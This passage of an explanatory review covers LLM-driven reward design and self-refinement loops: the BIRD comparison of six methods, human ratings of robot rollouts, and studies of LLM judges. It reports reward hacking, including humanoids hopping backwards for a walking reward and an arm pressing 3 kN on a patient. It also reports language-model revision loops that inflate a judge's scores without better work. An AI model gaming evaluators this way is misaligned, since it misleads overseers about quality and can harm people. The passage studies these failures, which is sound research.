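*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured this effect in language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better on a small set of questions. With 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on new questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The first rewrite often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later rewrites improved on the version they would replace. The experiments involved no robots, but a reward search also keeps whatever scores best on a limited test.

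Testing the winner on new episodes corrects a lucky score, because the luck won't repeat, but it doesn't expose hacking. A humanoid that throws the package will throw it in the new episodes too and score just as well. Detecting this hack requires a different evaluator that measures how the package moved.

### Six methods on the same budget

The broadest test of refinement loops so far is *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, published in October 2026. It introduced BIRD, a framework that represents 14 published methods as settings of one program, so that differences in results come from the methods and not their implementations. It compared six of the methods: Eureka, REvolve, RF-Agent, R\*, CARD and RDA. Claude Opus 5 wrote every reward. Each method trained eight candidates in each of five rounds, or 40 policies per search, except CARD, which trained four.

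The 21 tasks came from four simulated benchmarks. Ten were manipulation tasks from Meta-World, and five used simple bodies such as Hopper and Half-Cheetah in the MuJoCo simulator. Four came from Assistax, in which a robot arm cares for a patient, for example by feeding them. The other two, walking and crawling with a humanoid, came from HumanoidBench.

REvolve scored highest overall but came second to RDA on HumanoidBench. It ran without human feedback, ranking candidates by the benchmark's own measures. The other methods performed similarly, and none was consistently better than another.

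The researchers then tested 30 design choices by switching each one on in Eureka, RDA or CARD, across nine tasks. Only four clearly raised the benchmark score:

- giving the language model the last four turns of its history
- summarising the feedback before sending it
- ranking candidates by task success
- grading the saved policy that earned the most under its own reward, not the one from the end of training

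With 30 choices and 95% confidence intervals, chance could easily account for one of the four. The last choice, keeping the saved policy with the highest reward, helps when a policy gets worse late in training. But if the reward function has a loophole, that policy may be the one that exploits it most, and the benchmark score would reveal this only if the exploit lowered it.

Later rounds of refinement brought smaller gains. The researchers think this is because most of the rewards were weighted sums, and later revisions mainly adjusted the weights. They also ran Eureka with a fixed total of 16 candidates, split in different ways, from one round of 16 to 16 rounds of one. The split hardly mattered on seven of the ten Meta-World tasks. On the other three (opening a drawer, inserting a peg, and picking up and placing an object), the single round did worst, so feedback seems to help when the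 first attempts don't already solve the task.

Refinement didn't bring the generated rewards closer to the benchmark's own. The researchers measured the EPIC distance between each round's best reward and the reference reward. On Meta-World, the average distance rose slightly for all four methods. It fell significantly in only 1 of 40 combinations of method and task, and rose in 10. Distance also had almost no correlation with the benchmark score. The rewards may not have gotten worse, since the reference reward is only a proxy and the comparison used only the states that a competent policy visits. But the results don't suggest that repeated revision converges on the reward a human expert would have written.

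Finally, the researchers searched for a better method, starting from RDA. They tried 24 configurations on four Meta-World tasks and stopped at one they call ERA-U, which scored 0.21 higher than RDA on a scale from 0 to 1. A variant, ERA-S, ranks candidates by the reference reward instead of a VLM judge's rating. ERA-S and ERA-U came first and second across all 21 tasks, and kept those places when the development tasks were left out, so the gain in benchmark score was not just luck. But neither variant consistently completed the Assistax and HumanoidBench tasks in a way that looked natural to people.

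### What people saw in the rollouts

To interpret the scores, two of the researchers rated 257 clips of trained policies without knowing which method had produced each one. They rated completion (whether the robot did the task) and, on most clips, naturalness (whether it did the task the way the raters expected), each on a five-point scale. The table compares the average completion rating with the average benchmark score for the same clips, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

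| Benchmark | Clips | Average benchmark score | Average completion rating | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| MuJoCo | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The correlations on Assistax and HumanoidBench are both low, but probably for opposite reasons. On Assistax, people's scores were higher than the benchmark's. The arm reached the patient and held a plausible pose, but the raters often couldn't see whether the tool was touching the right place. The benchmark could measure this, so its scores were probably more accurate. On HumanoidBench, people's scores were much lower than the benchmark's. The benchmark rewarded upright, forward-moving behaviour that the raters didn't regard as walking or crawling, so here the raters are more likely to be right. The Assistax correlation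 is also very uncertain, with an interval from 0 to 0.76.

Nine of the 67 HumanoidBench clips earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural, so a high reward did not guarantee a normal gait. But these nine clips are little evidence of whether high reward leads to strange movement. Nearly every HumanoidBench clip looked unnatural, with 70 of 73 naturalness ratings at the bottom of the scale, so nine out of nine would be unsurprising even if reward and naturalness were unrelated.

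Two scripted policies give better evidence that the reward function is to blame. The researchers programmed one humanoid to hop while facing backwards and another to rock in place, and both earned about as much as the high-scoring trained policies. These movements were scripted, so the training algorithm can't explain their scores. The walking reward multiplies terms for standing upright, moving at about 1 metre per second and using little effort, none of which describes a walking gait. Five of the six methods had access to the benchmark's measures, and all five except CARD ranked their candidates on such tasks by the reference reward. Ranking by the walking reward doesn't favour walking over hopping.

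The most worrying clip came from an Assistax task in which a robot arm has to scratch an itch. A trained policy earned at least 75% of the reference reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kg and enough to cause severe pain. The reference reward includes terms for contact force, but they evidently didn't lower this policy's score much, perhaps because the reward adds up over 1,000 steps and a short spike affects only a few of them. The policy scored poorly on a separate Assistax reward based on human preferences. The simulator therefore had the information needed to catch the problem, but the measure that ranked the candidates gave it too little weight.

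The study is small, and both raters co-wrote the paper and knew its purpose. On the few clips they both rated, their ratings correlated at 0.83 for completion but only 0.54 for naturalness. Of the 75 clips with high completion ratings, 11 (15%) had low naturalness ratings. This percentage isn't an estimate of how often refinement produces hacks, because the researchers chose clips to cover a range of scores.

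Unnatural movement isn't always a failure. If someone only needs a robot to cross a warehouse, a strange gait may be fine as long as it's safe and doesn't wear out the joints. A policy that hops backwards has hacked the reward if the designer wanted walking, but not if the designer wanted only forward motion. Pressing on a patient with 3 kilonewtons, however, is a failure under any reasonable reading of the task.

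The ratings also don't compare early rounds with late ones. They show that bad behaviour remained in policies from these searches, but not whether refinement made it more or less common.

### Earlier evidence from essays

Two years earlier, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had seen a refinement loop raise its own scores without improving the work. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, they had a language model revise college application essays. One copy acted as the judge, which scored and commented on each essay using a written rubric. Another acted as the author and rewrote the essay in response. They repeated this five times for each of 23 essays under four conditions, and hired 23 people with a background in the humanities to grade the results using the same rubric.

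When GPT-3.5 both revised the text and judged it, the judge's scores climbed well above the human scores, which stalled and then fell in the last round. The judge and the human raters agreed closely only on grammar and punctuation. The divergence came from revising in response to the judge's feedback, since the loop did not select among candidates or update any weights.

The judge's scores depended heavily on which earlier drafts it had seen. A second GPT-3.5 judge, which saw each essay on its own, gave scores close to the human ones. The gap between the loop's judge and the human graders was also no longer statistically significant when the author and judge saw different numbers of earlier drafts. This suggests a simple precaution for reward design: have a fresh copy of the judge grade the final policy without seeing earlier rounds. With GPT-4, the inflation was milder and human scores were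 rising by the end.

Both models are several generations old, and later studies with newer models have tested related questions without repeating the experiment. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, Kim (2026) had a model convert images of tables into code and revise its output seven times using a judge's comments. The task has correct answers, so Kim could measure quality exactly. Quality fell slightly on one dataset (from 0.792 to 0.772 on a scale from 0 to 1) and stayed flat on the other.

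Some revisions were better than the first attempt, but the judge couldn't reliably identify them. On the dataset where quality fell, choosing by the judge's score did worse than keeping the first attempt. On the other dataset, it achieved at most about 28% of the possible improvement. Removing the judge's comments didn't stop the decline, so the damage seems to have come from repeated rewriting. Rewriting can damage reward code in the same way. For example, GPT-4 dropped the penalty for a low torso while fixing another problem with the humanoid's gait.

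*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) shows a much larger gap, but in a model trained on the judge's verdicts. On school mathematics problems, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. When the researchers rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose slightly and the judge's scores didn't become inflated, which shows that the inflation came from training on the judge's verdicts rather than from training in general.

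### Why BIRD and RDA point in different directions

Lee and colleagues' results for RDA suggest that refinement can correct a policy that succeeds in the wrong way. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, however, such policies survived five rounds of refinement by methods that included RDA. In both studies, a high success rate could hide bad behaviour. Several differences in study design could explain why the results differ on whether refinement corrects it.

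Of the six methods in the BIRD comparison, only RDA sent the language model a written account of what went wrong. The others mainly sent back scores and training statistics, which contain little or nothing about how natural a movement looks. Most of the BIRD results therefore come from loops in which the language model received little or no information about the problem. The published ratings aren't broken down by method, so they don't show whether RDA's policies looked more natural than Eureka's.

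The level of detail in the instructions also matters. Lee and colleagues told the humanoid to stand behind the package, stay in contact with it and push it, so a judge could compare the video with each requirement. Their humanoid tasks also didn't include plain walking or crawling. The BIRD researchers note that task descriptions usually specify the goal but leave out much of how to achieve it. If the request is only to walk, the judge has no stated criteria for deciding whether a strange gait counts.

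A judge can miss reward hacking that doesn't show up in its inputs. In RDA's original experiments, GPT-5 received reward values as well as images, which helped it detect the humanoid pushing with its torso. The BIRD version of RDA gave its judge 20 evenly spaced frames from each rollout, or about one for every 50 steps of a 1,000-step episode. These frames are unlikely to reveal a brief spike in force. ERA-U adds information about the simulator's state, which should help with forces and speeds. In the human study, some camera angles hid the part of the scene that mattered. A VLM judge scored those clips anyway, and the researchers found the problem only when people looked at them.

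Lee and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to rate the alignment of final policies, while the BIRD study used people. The BIRD researchers also compared Opus 5's completion ratings with the benchmark score. On low-scoring policies, Opus 5's ratings were about as close to the score as human ratings were. On high-scoring policies, its ratings differed from the score by about 0.42 on average, compared with about 0.23 for people. The researchers conclude that Opus 5 is least reliable at telling a good policy from a very good one, which could limit how far a refinement loop guided by it can improve.

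That conclusion may be slightly too harsh on the judge. The HumanoidBench score rewards hopping backwards, so a judge that correctly rated this as not walking would also differ from the score. GPT-4.1 may also have different weaknesses from Opus 5, and it was rating how well a policy followed instructions, not whether the policy completed the task, so the 0.42 is weak evidence of how accurate the ratings of RDA's policies were.

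The two sets of results are compatible if refinement mainly corrects faults that the judge has been told to look for and can detect. The torso push met both conditions. The instruction asked only for contact, but one of the subtasks RDA derived from it was to place both hands on the box, and the reward values included a measure of hand contact. ROOT's results also fit this explanation, because its users specified the gait and its prompt gave priority to the simulator's measurements. If, as seems likely, the instruction set no limit on the force on the patient's arm and the judge had only pictures, that fault met neither condition.
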